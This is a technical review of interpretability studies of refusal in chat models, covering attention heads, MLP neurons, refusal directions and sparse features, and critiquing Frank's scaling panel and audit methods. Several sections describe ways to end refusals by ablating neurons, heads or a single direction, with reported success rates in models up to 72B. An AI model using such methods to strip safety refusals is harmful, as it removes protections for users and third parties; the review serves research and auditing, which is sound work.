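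Counting refusals makes a group look stronger than the sum of its parts even when the internal effects add up. In Phi-4-mini, altering one head ended 1 of 33 refusals, while altering ten ended 25. Additive effects can produce a similar pattern. In the earlier example of ten redundant heads, each removal lowers the refusal score by the same amount, but the model keeps refusing until the fifth. Additivity therefore has to be tested on a continuous score rather than a count of refusals.

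Liu and colleagues did this for MLP neurons. Their score F is the average logit of words that open a refusal minus the average for words that open a compliant answer. For neurons i and j, they measured the departure from additivity as

ε = |ΔF(i and j) − ΔF(i) − ΔF(j)| / |ΔF(i and j)|

where ΔF is the change in the score when they disable the neurons in brackets. They tested 105 pairs in four models. In Qwen3-4B, the average departure was 2.2% for neurons with measurable effects of their own. Neurons in the same layer don't read one another's output, which helps to explain the low figure. Additivity is much less likely for a gate and its amplifiers, which form a chain across layers. Liu and colleagues also point out that their test can't detect interactions among components whose separate effects are too small to measure, and a redundant circuit consists of exactly such components.

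An auditor could learn more by altering nested groups of one, two, four and eight heads and plotting the continuous score against the number of heads altered. A straight line would suggest that the heads contribute independently. If the score falls faster as more heads are added, the heads or other components are probably compensating for one another. If the fall levels off, the later heads probably depended on the earlier ones. The order of adding heads affects the curve, so the test is worth repeating with several orders.

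Among the heads that Frank examined, one set, which includes the gate, pushes towards refusal and another pushes against it. Within each set, the heads vary together from prompt to prompt, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.78 in the first and 0.6 to 0.88 in the second, while the leading heads of the two sets correlate at −0.86. These correlations suggest that an auditor should sort candidate heads by sign before forming a group, although they do not show that the heads influence each other, since all of them could be responding to the same feature of the prompt.

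### The refusal direction as a group intervention

Because the residual stream is a sum, h = Σ x_c, removing a direction r of unit length from the stream amounts to removing it from every component's output:

h − (r · h) r = Σ [x_c − (r · x_c) r]

In Qwen3-8B this sum covers 1,152 heads, 36 MLP blocks and the token's initial embedding. Frank's directional intervention alters one head's signal and leaves the rest of the sum in place. Removing a direction from the whole stream can therefore end refusal in a model where altering any single head does little.

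In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that removing one direction stopped refusal in thirteen chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. An auditor could conclude that refusal in those models depended on a signal along that direction, but not how many components wrote or read it. The result fits either a compact circuit or a signal spread thinly over hundreds of heads.

In Frank's experiments, intervening on a direction had a much larger effect than intervening on a single head. In Qwen3-8B, he subtracted increasing amounts of the direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls, at the layers where the detection signal forms. Refusals of the eight Tiananmen prompts fell steadily from eight to none, whereas swapping the activation of head L17.H17 closed about 1% of the average gap in likelihood. When he added the direction to control prompts, the effect depended on the subject.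 At the highest strength, the model refused 75% of the controls in two categories and 50% in another, but in the categories matched to Hong Kong and Falun Gong it gave slanted answers and never refused. Each category had only eight prompts, and the figures come from an automated count.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derives eleven refusal directions from prompts that models decline for different reasons, such as hate speech, missing information or a request the model cannot carry out. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of the eleven had much the same effect on refusal rates. The responses differed mainly in wording. A direction derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while one derived from safety refusals produced warnings about harm.

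The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control for how readily the model refuses. Their main table is weak support for this, because at the strengths shown the models refused nearly everything, even harmless prompts. Any two directions will look alike once refusal is close to 100%. Removing directions showed much clearer differences between them. The table below gives the percentage of refusals that became non-refusals, pooled over all categories.

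| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| From wrongly refused harmless prompts | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| From requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| From a mixture of all eleven categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A single direction still ends most refusals if the researchers compute it from a mixed sample, so the categories seem to share a component that the narrower samples capture poorly. The paper also reports that removing the safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma, since several of the eleven categories concern safety. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers make no claim about models of 70 billion or more.

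*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for directions that are perpendicular to one another. It reports *refusal cones* of up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone consists of several perpendicular directions and all their combinations with non-negative weights. Removing any direction in the cone should weaken refusal of harmful prompts, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

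Removing either of two perpendicular directions can end refusal, and adding either can cause it. Both effects would occur if later layers turned a signal along the first direction into a signal along the second. Removing either direction would break this chain, and adding either would trigger the steps after it. The harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found may be related in this way. Five perpendicular directions could therefore be stages of one process, so the number of dimensions is not a reliable count of separate mechanisms.

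The way researchers find cones calls for similar caution. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), which repeats the search on Qwen3 models, describes the search as an optimisation that rewards directions for having these two effects. Directions trained to change refusal may do so through a mechanism that the model rarely uses on ordinary prompts. A direction computed by averaging real activations, as in the work of Arditi and colleagues, is less prone to this.

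### Neurons in the MLP blocks

An MLP block is a large unit to alter as a whole, so several research groups have worked with individual neurons. A model can have hundreds of thousands of these.

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, selected the 0.1% of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts and set them to zero. In eight chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the share of 100 harmful prompts refused fell by 32 to 85 percentage points. The fall was also large in the biggest models, from 86% to 18% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 78% to 8% in Qwen2.5-72B. The paper reports a relative reduction of over 50% for every model, but its results show 44% for Llama-3.2-3B and 36% for Qwen2.5-3B.

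Herring and colleagues checked for general damage more thoroughly than most. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed within a point of its original level. The replies contained little repetition, but a repetition measure can't detect fluent text that ignores the question. The researchers also had a language model grade how fully the replies complied with the harmful requests. This score rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models, even though the Llama refusal rates fell by 54 points on average. Many of the Llama replies may have contained no refusal wording but still not provided what the prompt asked for.

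The baseline refusal rate also differs between experiments, with the unaltered Llama-3.2-1B refusing 43% of prompts in one and 90% in another. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to the number of prompts they used to select neurons, but that number can't affect the model before they disable any neurons.

Liu and colleagues give a more direct reason to suspect a change of wording. They scored each neuron by how strongly it pushes the output towards refusal words, multiplied by how much its activity changed when they slightly altered the prompt. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring neurons (0.014% of the total) changed the form of the reply on about 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but the model complied with only three of the 520, each time with a disclaimer. These neurons appear to control how the model phrases a refusal and to have little influence on whether it refuses.

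The selection method probably contributes to this result. The score favours neurons that write refusal words directly, much as output attribution favours heads near the output. When the researchers defined the score with a different refusal word, only 30% of the top neurons stayed the same, which also suggests that the group is tied to particular wording. A keyword count would have classed many of these rephrased replies as non-refusals. Herring and colleagues disabled about seven times the share of neurons and selected them differently, so their result may partly reflect a real change in whether the models refused, but keyword counts can't show how much.

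The effect of intervening on such groups also varies by model family. Liu and colleagues report that disabling the selected neurons reduced the refusal score by 61% in a Qwen model but did not reduce it in a Gemma model. They think a normalisation step after the Gemma model's MLP block cancels the change. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) claims that intervening on a group is unnecessary, based on seven chat models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 families.

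Herring and colleagues also applied their method to the eight base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. They again found neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, mostly in the last tenth of the layers, but disabling these neurons mainly changed the content of the text. They infer that later training gave an existing distinction a new function. However, most base models rarely refuse, so there was little refusal to remove. Disabling the neurons in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which refused most often, reduced its refusal rate from 35% to 21%.

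### Learned features

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a group of neurons hard to interpret. Researchers can instead train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, and researchers can often describe what activates it.

Which features end up in a group again depends on how they are selected. *EmoRSS* (2026) selects the features whose directions lie closest to a refusal direction, so it can only find features that resemble a direction the researchers already have. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* selects features that are active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. For each of its eleven categories, the paper averages the directions of the top ten such features and adds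 the result to the model's activations. This increased refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts, while random sets of features of the same size had much weaker and less regular effects. Few other group results on refusal include a control of this kind.

A small core of features ranked near the top for many of the categories, while others were specific to one or a few, such as a feature connected with legal disclaimers. This pattern would explain why one mixed direction ends most refusals and why the narrower directions still differ. But the feature labels are uncertain, since a language model helped write them and related some shared features to harm in one dataset and to model abilities in another. The same paper cites work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. An auditor who ranks features by their activity in the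 unaltered model would miss these, and they could still cause a refusal after the obvious features are removed.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the best-known study of a production model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP blocks with a more interpretable substitute made of sparse features, traced which features fed into which, and grouped related ones by hand. In their account, features for specific kinds of harm feed a general group for harmful requests, which in turn promotes refusal. Post-training seems to have assembled this general group. This account is closer to a mechanism than a ranked list of heads, because it identifies what each group represents and what it acts on. However, the tracing treats each head's attention pattern as given, so it cannot explain why a head like L17.H17 attends to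 "Tiananmen". The researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Damage, search and controls

The more components an auditor alters, the harder it is to distinguish an effect on refusal from general damage, and automated scoring can mistake damaged output for either compliance or refusal. In Kwon's experiments, a keyword count scored nonsense as non-refusal, so refusal appeared to have been eliminated. Herring and colleagues tested an older method that shifts the whole residual stream. At full strength, it made Qwen2.5-72B write degenerate text, and the refusal rate measured by their keyword count rose from 66% to 98%.

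There are also too many groups of heads to test them all. Phi-4-mini has 768 attention heads, which can form about 2 × 10²² different groups of ten. Frank tested one such group. It worked, but other groups might work as well or better, and some of its ten heads may contribute nothing.

To check for unnecessary heads in a group, an auditor can restore the heads one at a time and see whether refusal returns. For Frank's group, that would take ten more conditions, or 330 more replies at 33 per condition. Even if no head can be left out of a group, other groups may work just as well. In the example of ten redundant heads, removing any five ends refusal but removing four does not, so there are 252 minimal groups of five. Two auditors could therefore publish lists with no head in common, each containing only half of the ten-head circuit.

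Auditors need random controls for groups of heads, as they do for single heads, and these should match the tested group in size as well as depth. If the tested group were no different from 19 random groups, it would have a one in twenty chance of showing the largest effect, so 19 is about the minimum for a test at the conventional 5% significance level. Tests of directions or features could likewise use 19 random directions or feature sets. Controls matter more for larger groups, because altering any fifth of a model's heads may well change its behaviour.

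Testing on harmless prompts shows whether an intervention has damaged the model more generally. When the intervention is meant to increase refusal, these prompts also show whether the model has become more selective or just refuses more of everything. The most sensitive test of this uses prompts that look harmful but are not, like the ones Obidov and colleagues used.

A person or a tested classifier also has to sort a sample of the replies into at least three classes: refusals, coherent answers to the request, and everything else. The 198 labelled replies from Phi-4-mini would be a good place to start, since raters could reread the 25 non-refusals from the ten-head condition in an afternoon.

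## Repeating the measurements on larger models

Most of the results on single heads come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Frank also ran two of his tests on twelve models from six developers, the largest with 72 billion parameters, using 120 prompt pairs for each. One test, interchange, swaps a head's activation between matched prompts. The other, the directional intervention, reverses and enlarges a head's signal along one direction. His claim that interchange keeps working on large models while single-head ablation fails comes from comparing these two tests.

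### The panel

For each model, Frank reports the head with the best result on each test. Necessity is the share of the baseline gap that closes when he replaces a head's activation on the sensitive prompt with its activation on the control prompt. He gives the directional effect in nats (units of natural-log probability) per token.

| Model | Best head by interchange | Necessity | Best head by directional intervention | Effect (nats per token) |
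|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.4% | L13.H2 | 1.015 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | L27.H1 | 3.0% | L23.H15 | 0.039 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | L13.H7 | 3.4% | L13.H7 | 1.422 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L25.H1 | 2.4% | L18.H15 | 0.906 |
| Mistral-7B | L31.H22 | 1.0% | L31.H25 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.1% | L22.H7 | 0.137 |
| Gemma-2-9B | L38.H14 | 1.9% | L24.H7 | 0.129 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | L19.H23 | 4.7% | L19.H23 | 0.110 |
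| Phi-4 (14B) | L38.H25 | 2.6% | L24.H15 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-32B | L56.H3 | 3.2% | L56.H3 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | L26.H40 | 2.0% | L23.H48 | 0.382 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | L79.H11 | 1.3% | L77.H5 | 0.016 |

The best head by interchange is the one with the highest sum of average necessity and average sufficiency. This rule is looser than the one Frank used to test the gate in Qwen3-8B, because it does not require both averages to be positive. The two tests agree on the best head in only four of the twelve models, so the two columns of results describe different heads in the other eight.

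The evidence on size comes from four pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same generation of the same family. Depth is the position of the best interchange head, as a percentage of the model's layers.

| Family | Sizes | Largest directional effect | Necessity | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B to 9B | 8 times weaker | 8.4% to 1.9% | 50% to 90% |
| Qwen3 | 8B to 32B | 1.3 times weaker | 1.1% to 3.2% | 47% to 88% |
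| Phi-4 | 3.8B to 14B | 17 times weaker | 3.4% to 2.6% | 33% to 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B to 72B | 58 times weaker | 2.4% to 1.3% | 89% to 99% |

The depths for the Phi-4 pair appear to use the wrong layer counts. Phi-4-mini has 32 layers and Phi-4 has 40, which would put the heads at 41% and 95%. The selected head is still deeper in the larger model of every pair.

The directional effect falls in all four pairs, while necessity triples in one pair and never drops below 1%. Interchange appears to hold up better, but the comparison mixes different units, heads and selection methods.

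### Shares and raw units

Necessity is a share of the baseline gap, while the directional effect is a raw change in log-probability. Suppose the gap is 5 nats in a small model and 1 nat in a large one, and swapping a head closes 2% of it in both. The swap then changes the log-probability by 0.10 nats in the small model and 0.02 nats in the large one, so the raw effect of interchange is five times smaller in the large model even though its share of the gap is the same.

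The panel does not list each model's gap, but its figures are enough to calculate how much smaller the gap would have to be in the larger model to explain why the two measures fell by different amounts. In Gemma-2, the directional effect fell 7.9-fold and necessity fell 4.4-fold, so the gap would have to be 1.8 times smaller. The factor is about 4 for Qwen3, 13 for Phi-4 and 31 for Qwen2.5.

The units may explain the whole discrepancy in Gemma-2, since one model's gap could easily be half another's. They almost certainly don't explain all of it in Qwen2.5. If the 7-billion-parameter model has a gap of about 4.9 nats, as Qwen3-8B does, the gap at 72 billion would have to be 0.16 nats. Each token of a reply about the Berlin Wall would then be only about 15% less probable after the question about Tiananmen Square, which is implausible for a capable model. Some other difference between the two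 tests must contribute to the discrepancy in the Qwen2.5 pair, and probably in the Phi-4 pair too.

### Candidates in the last layer

L79.H11, the interchange candidate in Qwen2.5-72B, is in the last of the model's 80 layers (numbered from zero), so there are no later heads for it to trigger. It therefore cannot be the kind of gate that L17.H17 may be in Qwen3-8B. The same is true of L27.H1 in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, and of L31.H22 in Mistral-7B, which has 32.

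Interchange also measures a narrower effect in the last layer, where swapping a head such as L79.H11 can change the prediction of only the continuation's first token. In the procedure that Frank's revision describes, the swap covers only the prompt, and the score is the likelihood of the continuation. Information from earlier token positions reaches later ones only through attention, and no attention layer comes after the last one. The swap affects the first token's prediction either directly or through the one remaining MLP block.

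This is close to what output attribution measures. The argument for interchange was that it could find early heads, such as L17.H17, that write little directly but affect what later heads do. The result for the 72-billion-parameter model gives no evidence that interchange can still do this at that size. Llama-3.3-70B is a better test because 53 layers follow L26.H40, but that head's sufficiency score was slightly negative.

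### The best of a set of heads

Each figure in the panel is the best result from a set of candidates, and the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. If ten heads had no real effect and their errors were independent, the highest necessity score among them would average about 1.5 standard errors above zero. Frank selected on the sum of necessity and sufficiency, which lowers the selected head's average necessity to about 1.1 standard errors if the two scores are equally noisy. With a standard error of 1% of the gap, a selected head that does nothing would therefore show an average necessity of about 1.1%.

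The sign-reversal test ruled out a selection effect for Qwen3-8B, but it was not run on the other eleven models. Gemma-2-2B's 8.4% and GLM-Z1-9B's 4.7% are unlikely to be selection effects, but Mistral-7B's 1.0% could be one. Qwen2.5-72B's 1.3% is slightly higher than the Qwen3-8B result that passed the test, so it may well be real, depending on how noisy the larger model's scores are.

The nine screened models also had no knockout test, so an auditor cannot tell whether their candidates are gates, amplifiers or neither. The earlier version of the paper nonetheless claimed to detect the "gate-amplifier motif" in all twelve models.

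Testing only a shortlist of heads can also make effects look too small in large models. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 attention heads and Qwen2.5-72B has 5,120. A shortlist of ten covers 1.3% of the heads in the smaller model and 0.2% in the larger one, so it is more likely to miss the strongest head in the larger model.

### How much size explains

Model size is a poor predictor of the results across the panel. The directional effect is 0.906 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.015 in Mistral-7B, a 60-fold difference between two models of the same size. That is slightly more than the 58-fold fall from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-72B. Mistral-7B's effect is also as small as Qwen2.5-72B's, so effects this small can occur in small models too.

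Llama-3.3-70B has the fourth-largest directional effect of the twelve models, nearly ten times that of Llama-3.2-3B. Frank does not count these two as a pair, which is reasonable because they belong to different releases. As a pair, they would show the reverse pattern, with the directional effect rising from the smaller model to the larger while necessity falls from 3.0% to 2.0%.

The rank correlation between model size and effect, calculated from the panel's figures, is about −0.35 for the directional intervention and −0.34 for interchange necessity. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero, which would require a correlation of about 0.59 in magnitude with twelve models. By this measure, the two tests decline equally with size, but the directional effects vary more across models. The largest directional effect is 95 times the smallest, compared with a ratio of about 8 for the necessity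 scores.

The paired comparison is better than the panel-wide one because it holds the developer and generation constant, but it has only four pairs. If the directional effect were equally likely to rise or fall with size, it would fall in all four pairs one time in sixteen.

### Spreading a signal over more heads

In an earlier version, Frank attributed the weakening to routing being concentrated in a few heads in small models and distributed in large ones. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why one test would weaken more than the other.

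Let w be the rate at which the endpoint changes with each entry of a head's activation z. If the response is roughly linear, the necessity score N and the directional effect D of that head are

N = w · (z_s − z_c)

D = α (w · q)(z_s · q)

where z_s and z_c are the activations on the sensitive and control prompts, q is the direction the auditor alters and α is the strength, which was 5. Both formulas contain w once. If a larger model spreads the same work over four times as many heads, each head has a quarter of the influence, and N and D both fall to a quarter.

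Suppose ten heads together produce a gap of 4 nats, each contributing 0.4. Swapping one head closes 10% of the gap. If forty heads produce the same gap, each contributes 0.1 and swapping one closes 2.5%. A directional effect of 0.8 nats in the first model would likewise fall to 0.2 in the second. Dilution shrinks both effects by a factor of four, so it could not by itself eliminate the directional effect and leave the interchange effect intact.

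The ratio D/N changes only if q captures more or less of the signal that w responds to. In a larger model, q might capture less. The auditor estimates the direction q from a limited number of prompts, and the estimate may be noisier because residual stream vectors have 8,192 entries in Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. The head might also carry the difference between sensitive and control prompts in several directions rather than one. Interchange replaces the whole activation, so neither problem affects it.

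If this explanation is right, the directional intervention fails because of the direction used, and an auditor could address that by estimating the direction better or by zeroing the head. Another explanation, less favorable to interchange, is that the swap also transfers the subject of the control prompt, which would make the control continuation more likely in a model of any size.

The panel contains no test of ablation in the ordinary sense, because the directional intervention does not remove a head's output. Larger interventions did reduce refusal in models of this size. Herring and colleagues ablated neurons in the same Qwen2.5-72B and sharply reduced refusal, at least by a keyword count. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction and stopped refusal in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Both results could inform an audit, so interchange was not the only usable method at that scale,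 even when Frank claimed it was.

### The author's revision

Frank concedes most of these points in the October revision, which keeps the figures for all twelve models but interprets them more narrowly. The earlier version said that ablation "becomes unreliable" on larger models and that interchange "continues to identify the gate". The revision says only that the interchange screens remain informative under one fixed selection procedure. It calls the nine less-studied models "operational screens" and lists them separately from the three that were fully analyzed.

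He also dropped the claim that single gate and amplifier heads become "bands" of heads across adjacent layers in larger models. Only the Phi-4 entry in the earlier table of pairs supported this claim, giving the gate's position as layers 24 to 38. In the revision, he replaced that range with a single head, L38.H25, and stated that a selected head in one model need not correspond to a selected head in another.

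In the earlier version, he suggested that the selected head moves deeper because larger models need more layers to form the detection signal. In the revision, he leaves the change unexplained and says he did not check whether it holds for other scoring targets. One obvious possible cause is the attribution shortlist, which is biased towards heads near the output.

Frank's abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still includes the older claims about "bands" and the "only reliable audit". The revision is best read as his own correction of that abstract.

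### Training method

Two models of different sizes usually differ in other ways, including how the developer taught them to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) show in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* how much the teaching method can matter when size is constant. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, using three methods for each model. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example replies. The second adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third, ORPO, trains the model to prefer the better of two replies.

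To find the components responsible for refusal, the researchers patched activations between the harmful and harmless prompts in each of 256 pairs. They identified the five layers with the largest effects, used gradients to shortlist attention heads in those layers, and then tested the shortlisted heads and the MLP blocks by patching their activations directly.

In Llama, the most influential component after supervised fine-tuning was a head in layer 30 that works against refusal, with a normalised effect of −0.33. The model's size and architecture were the same under the other training methods, but the head's effect was −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15, less than half as strong, after ORPO. In the reasoning-trained version, the most influential component was the MLP block of layer 31, at +0.90.

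In Qwen3-8B, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods. After ORPO, one MLP block had an effect of +0.48, compared with +0.19 for the strongest attention head. An audit that tests only attention heads would miss most of such a circuit. If a developer's larger models rely more on MLP blocks because of how they were trained, the heads would seem to weaken with size.

The comparison between methods is not perfectly controlled because the training data differed. ORPO requires pairs of replies, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, whereas the other methods used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones. They also used a single random seed, and in Gemma the ranking of components changed considerably under resampling for two of the three methods. They tested one model size per family and leave open whether the results extend to larger models.

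### Model generation

A change of generation can matter about as much as a large change in size. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B are nearly the same size, but the directional effect falls from 0.906 nats in the first to 0.137 in the second, a factor of 6.6, and necessity falls by about half, from 2.4% to 1.1%. Within one generation, the directional effect falls by a factor of 8 from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B.

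Frank ran a separate, exploratory comparison of four Qwen models with 24 political prompts. Refusal was 4% in Qwen2.5-7B, 33% in Qwen3-8B and 0% in both Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, while an automated score for slanted answers rose from 2.62 to its maximum of 5. His earlier version described refusal as falling from 33% to 0% across three generations, which left out the initial rise. The largest single-head contribution to the refusal-versus-answer score was 0.38 in Qwen3-8B and between 0.05 and 0.15 in the Qwen3.5 models. An auditor comparing Qwen3-8B with a much larger Qwen3.5 model might have attributed that drop to size.

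The earlier version also reported that the circuit "relocates" between generations, because at most two of the top twenty heads had the same labels in successive models. This is almost no evidence about the mechanism, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and two separately trained models could use identical mechanisms in heads with different numbers. If labels matched only by chance, two lists of twenty from 1,152 heads would share about 0.35 labels on average, so an overlap of zero to two is roughly what one would expect whether or not the mechanism changed.

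Even training the same model twice can produce different circuits. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on the same data, changing only the random seed. Each version learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. One relied on four heads in the first layer, while another used those four plus four more in the last two layers. In the first of these, removing all four heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, but removing any one of them left it at 60% or higher.

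Each model Frank compared comes from a single training run. Without repeated runs of at least one size, nobody can tell how much of a 1.3-fold or even an 8-fold difference is due to variation between training runs.

### Architecture

The number of heads a model uses for a task can also depend on its architecture and training data. Xu examined *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated pattern (predicting B after "A B ... A"), in two research models of about the same size. Removing two heads from OLMo 1B eliminated nearly all of this ability. Removing three heads from Pythia 1B had a comparable effect, but eliminating the ability completely required removing eleven.

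Pythia 410M had a circuit at least as large as that of Pythia 1B, a bigger model. Removing three attention heads from Pythia 410M reduced its accuracy from 3.7% to 0.85%, and removing eleven reduced it to zero. One reason for the circuit's size may be that Pythia 410M has 384 heads, three times as many as Pythia 1B. Because a model with more parameters can have fewer heads, an auditor who wants to know whether a circuit has spread should report its size as a share of the heads available.

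These results are noisier than they look. Even before the intervention, Pythia 1B gave only 81 correct answers out of 2,000 (4.05%), and OLMo 1B gave only 20 (1.00%). When Xu removed random heads from the same layers of Pythia 1B with eight different seeds, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%, so random removal can also destroy most of this model's ability or increase it several times over.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues more generally that the type of attention matters more than the number of parameters. Many recent models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share the same key and value vectors. In a comparison of the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on three tasks, circuits were more concentrated and more stable in the models with grouped-query attention. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and much else, so this comparison can't isolate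 the effect of attention type. A result from within Qwen2.5 avoids that problem: above a certain size, the circuit for recalling facts collapsed to a single bottleneck, which contradicts the expectation that larger models always spread a task over more components.

Refusal may behave similarly. The research notes *Refusal Structure Across Models* report that removing a single refusal direction raised compliance to about 80% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to about 21% and 15% in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B and 3B. In this case the larger model has the more concentrated signal. The notes are not a formal study, and the models come from different releases, but the result fits the weak single-head effect that Frank found in Llama-3.2-3B.

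### Other tasks at larger sizes

Well before these refusal studies, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to examine how it selects the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Output attribution, inspection of attention patterns and activation patching all worked at that size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that produce the answer.

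At 70 billion parameters, explaining what these heads compute was harder than finding them. The researchers found that some heads partly represent a position in a list, such as "second item", but this explanation was incomplete when the usual answer letters were replaced with random labels. Interchange scores alone would not have been enough to establish what the heads compute.

A year later, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) compared circuits for several simple tasks in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithms stayed largely the same across sizes, but circuits in larger models tended to include more components. Refusal may follow the same pattern, with larger models detecting and routing harmful content in the same general way but using more heads for each step.

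The most relevant recent study, *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), examines how a model's own earlier answer influences its next one. The researchers compared conversations in which the model first answered "Yes" with ones in which it first answered "No". They ranked heads by a gradient estimate on half of the data. On the other half, they replaced the outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads in the "No" conversation with those from the "Yes" conversation and measured how much of the earlier answer's influence these heads carried.

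| Models | Share carried by the top ten heads |
|---|---|
| Three smallest instruction-tuned models | 1.06 to 1.44 |
| Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| Models with 70 to 72 billion parameters | 0.28 to 0.40 |

A share above 1 is possible because other heads have the opposite effect. Ten random heads accounted for a share between −0.01 and 0.10 in every model, so the top ten still have a clearly larger share than random heads in the largest models. But the top ten's share there is about a third or less of what it was in the smallest.

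This intervention is interchange, and its effect weakens as models get larger. The study uses one unit throughout, selects and tests heads on separate data, and includes random controls, all of which Frank's panel lacks. It doesn't concern refusal, and the effect may fall partly because the gradient estimate picks worse heads in larger models, or because ten heads are a smaller fraction of the total. Even so, it is good evidence against assuming that model size doesn't affect interchange scores.

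### Mixture-of-experts models

All twelve models in the panel are *dense*, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are *mixtures of experts*. They replace each MLP block with a set of smaller blocks, the experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. The size of such a model is ambiguous. OLMoE, for example, has about 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token.

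*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) looks for refusal in the routing. The researchers counted how often the router ranked each expert first over the last five tokens of harmful and harmless prompts. They reasoned that the two counts should differ greatly for an expert responsible for much of the refusal. Like a linear probe, such a count cannot show that refusal depends on the expert.

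In mixture-of-experts models, swapping a head's activation may also cause a later router to select different experts, which would replace a whole MLP computation rather than adjust it slightly. A small change in one head could then have a large effect on some prompts and almost none on others, and a gradient estimate would miss the switch. Auditors could record the router's choices before and after each swap and report results separately for prompts where the choices changed and prompts where they didn't.

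The only head-level circuit result covered here for a mixture-of-experts model concerns induction. Xu found four induction heads in OLMoE, and removing them reduced accuracy from 4.8% to zero. Removing four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.3%, so most of the drop was not specific to the induction heads.

Frank tested no model above 72 billion parameters and says the behaviour of larger ones is unknown. He also reports that his attribution method did not work with several architectures, including some multimodal models and some that write out their reasoning before answering. In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse could form during hundreds of tokens of reasoning rather than at the end of the prompt, so a swap confined to the prompt might miss it.

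### A measurement that would settle the question

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need models that differ in little else. They could take base models of several sizes from one family and train each to refuse using the same data and method, as Nguyen and colleagues did with a single size per family. Repeating the training with two or three random seeds at the smaller sizes would show how much the results vary when size stays the same.

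The auditor would then apply interchange, the directional intervention and zero ablation to the same heads in each model, and report every result in nats and as a share of the gap. To see how far the signal has spread, the auditor could rank the heads on half of the prompt pairs, then swap the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in the other half until the swap closes half of the gap. The table shows the results that some possible explanations predict for larger models.

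| What happens in larger models | Ratio of directional effect to necessity for the same head, both in nats | Heads needed to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| More heads share the same signal | Unchanged | More |
| The signal leaves the direction the auditor alters | Falls | Unchanged |
| MLP blocks take over from heads | Unchanged | More, or the swap never reaches half |
| Only the baseline gap shrinks, with each head's share unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

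Swapping MLP blocks as well as heads would show whether the signal is shared among more heads or has moved out of the heads. The auditor should also have people judge full replies that the model writes after the larger swaps.

These measurements don't require testing every head individually. In Qwen2.5-72B, ranking all 5,120 heads by gradient on 60 pairs would take 240 forward and backward passes. Swapping groups of ten different sizes, from 1 to 512 heads, in both directions on another 60 pairs would take 1,200 runs. Nineteen random control groups at each size would add 22,800 runs, which would be most of the computation.
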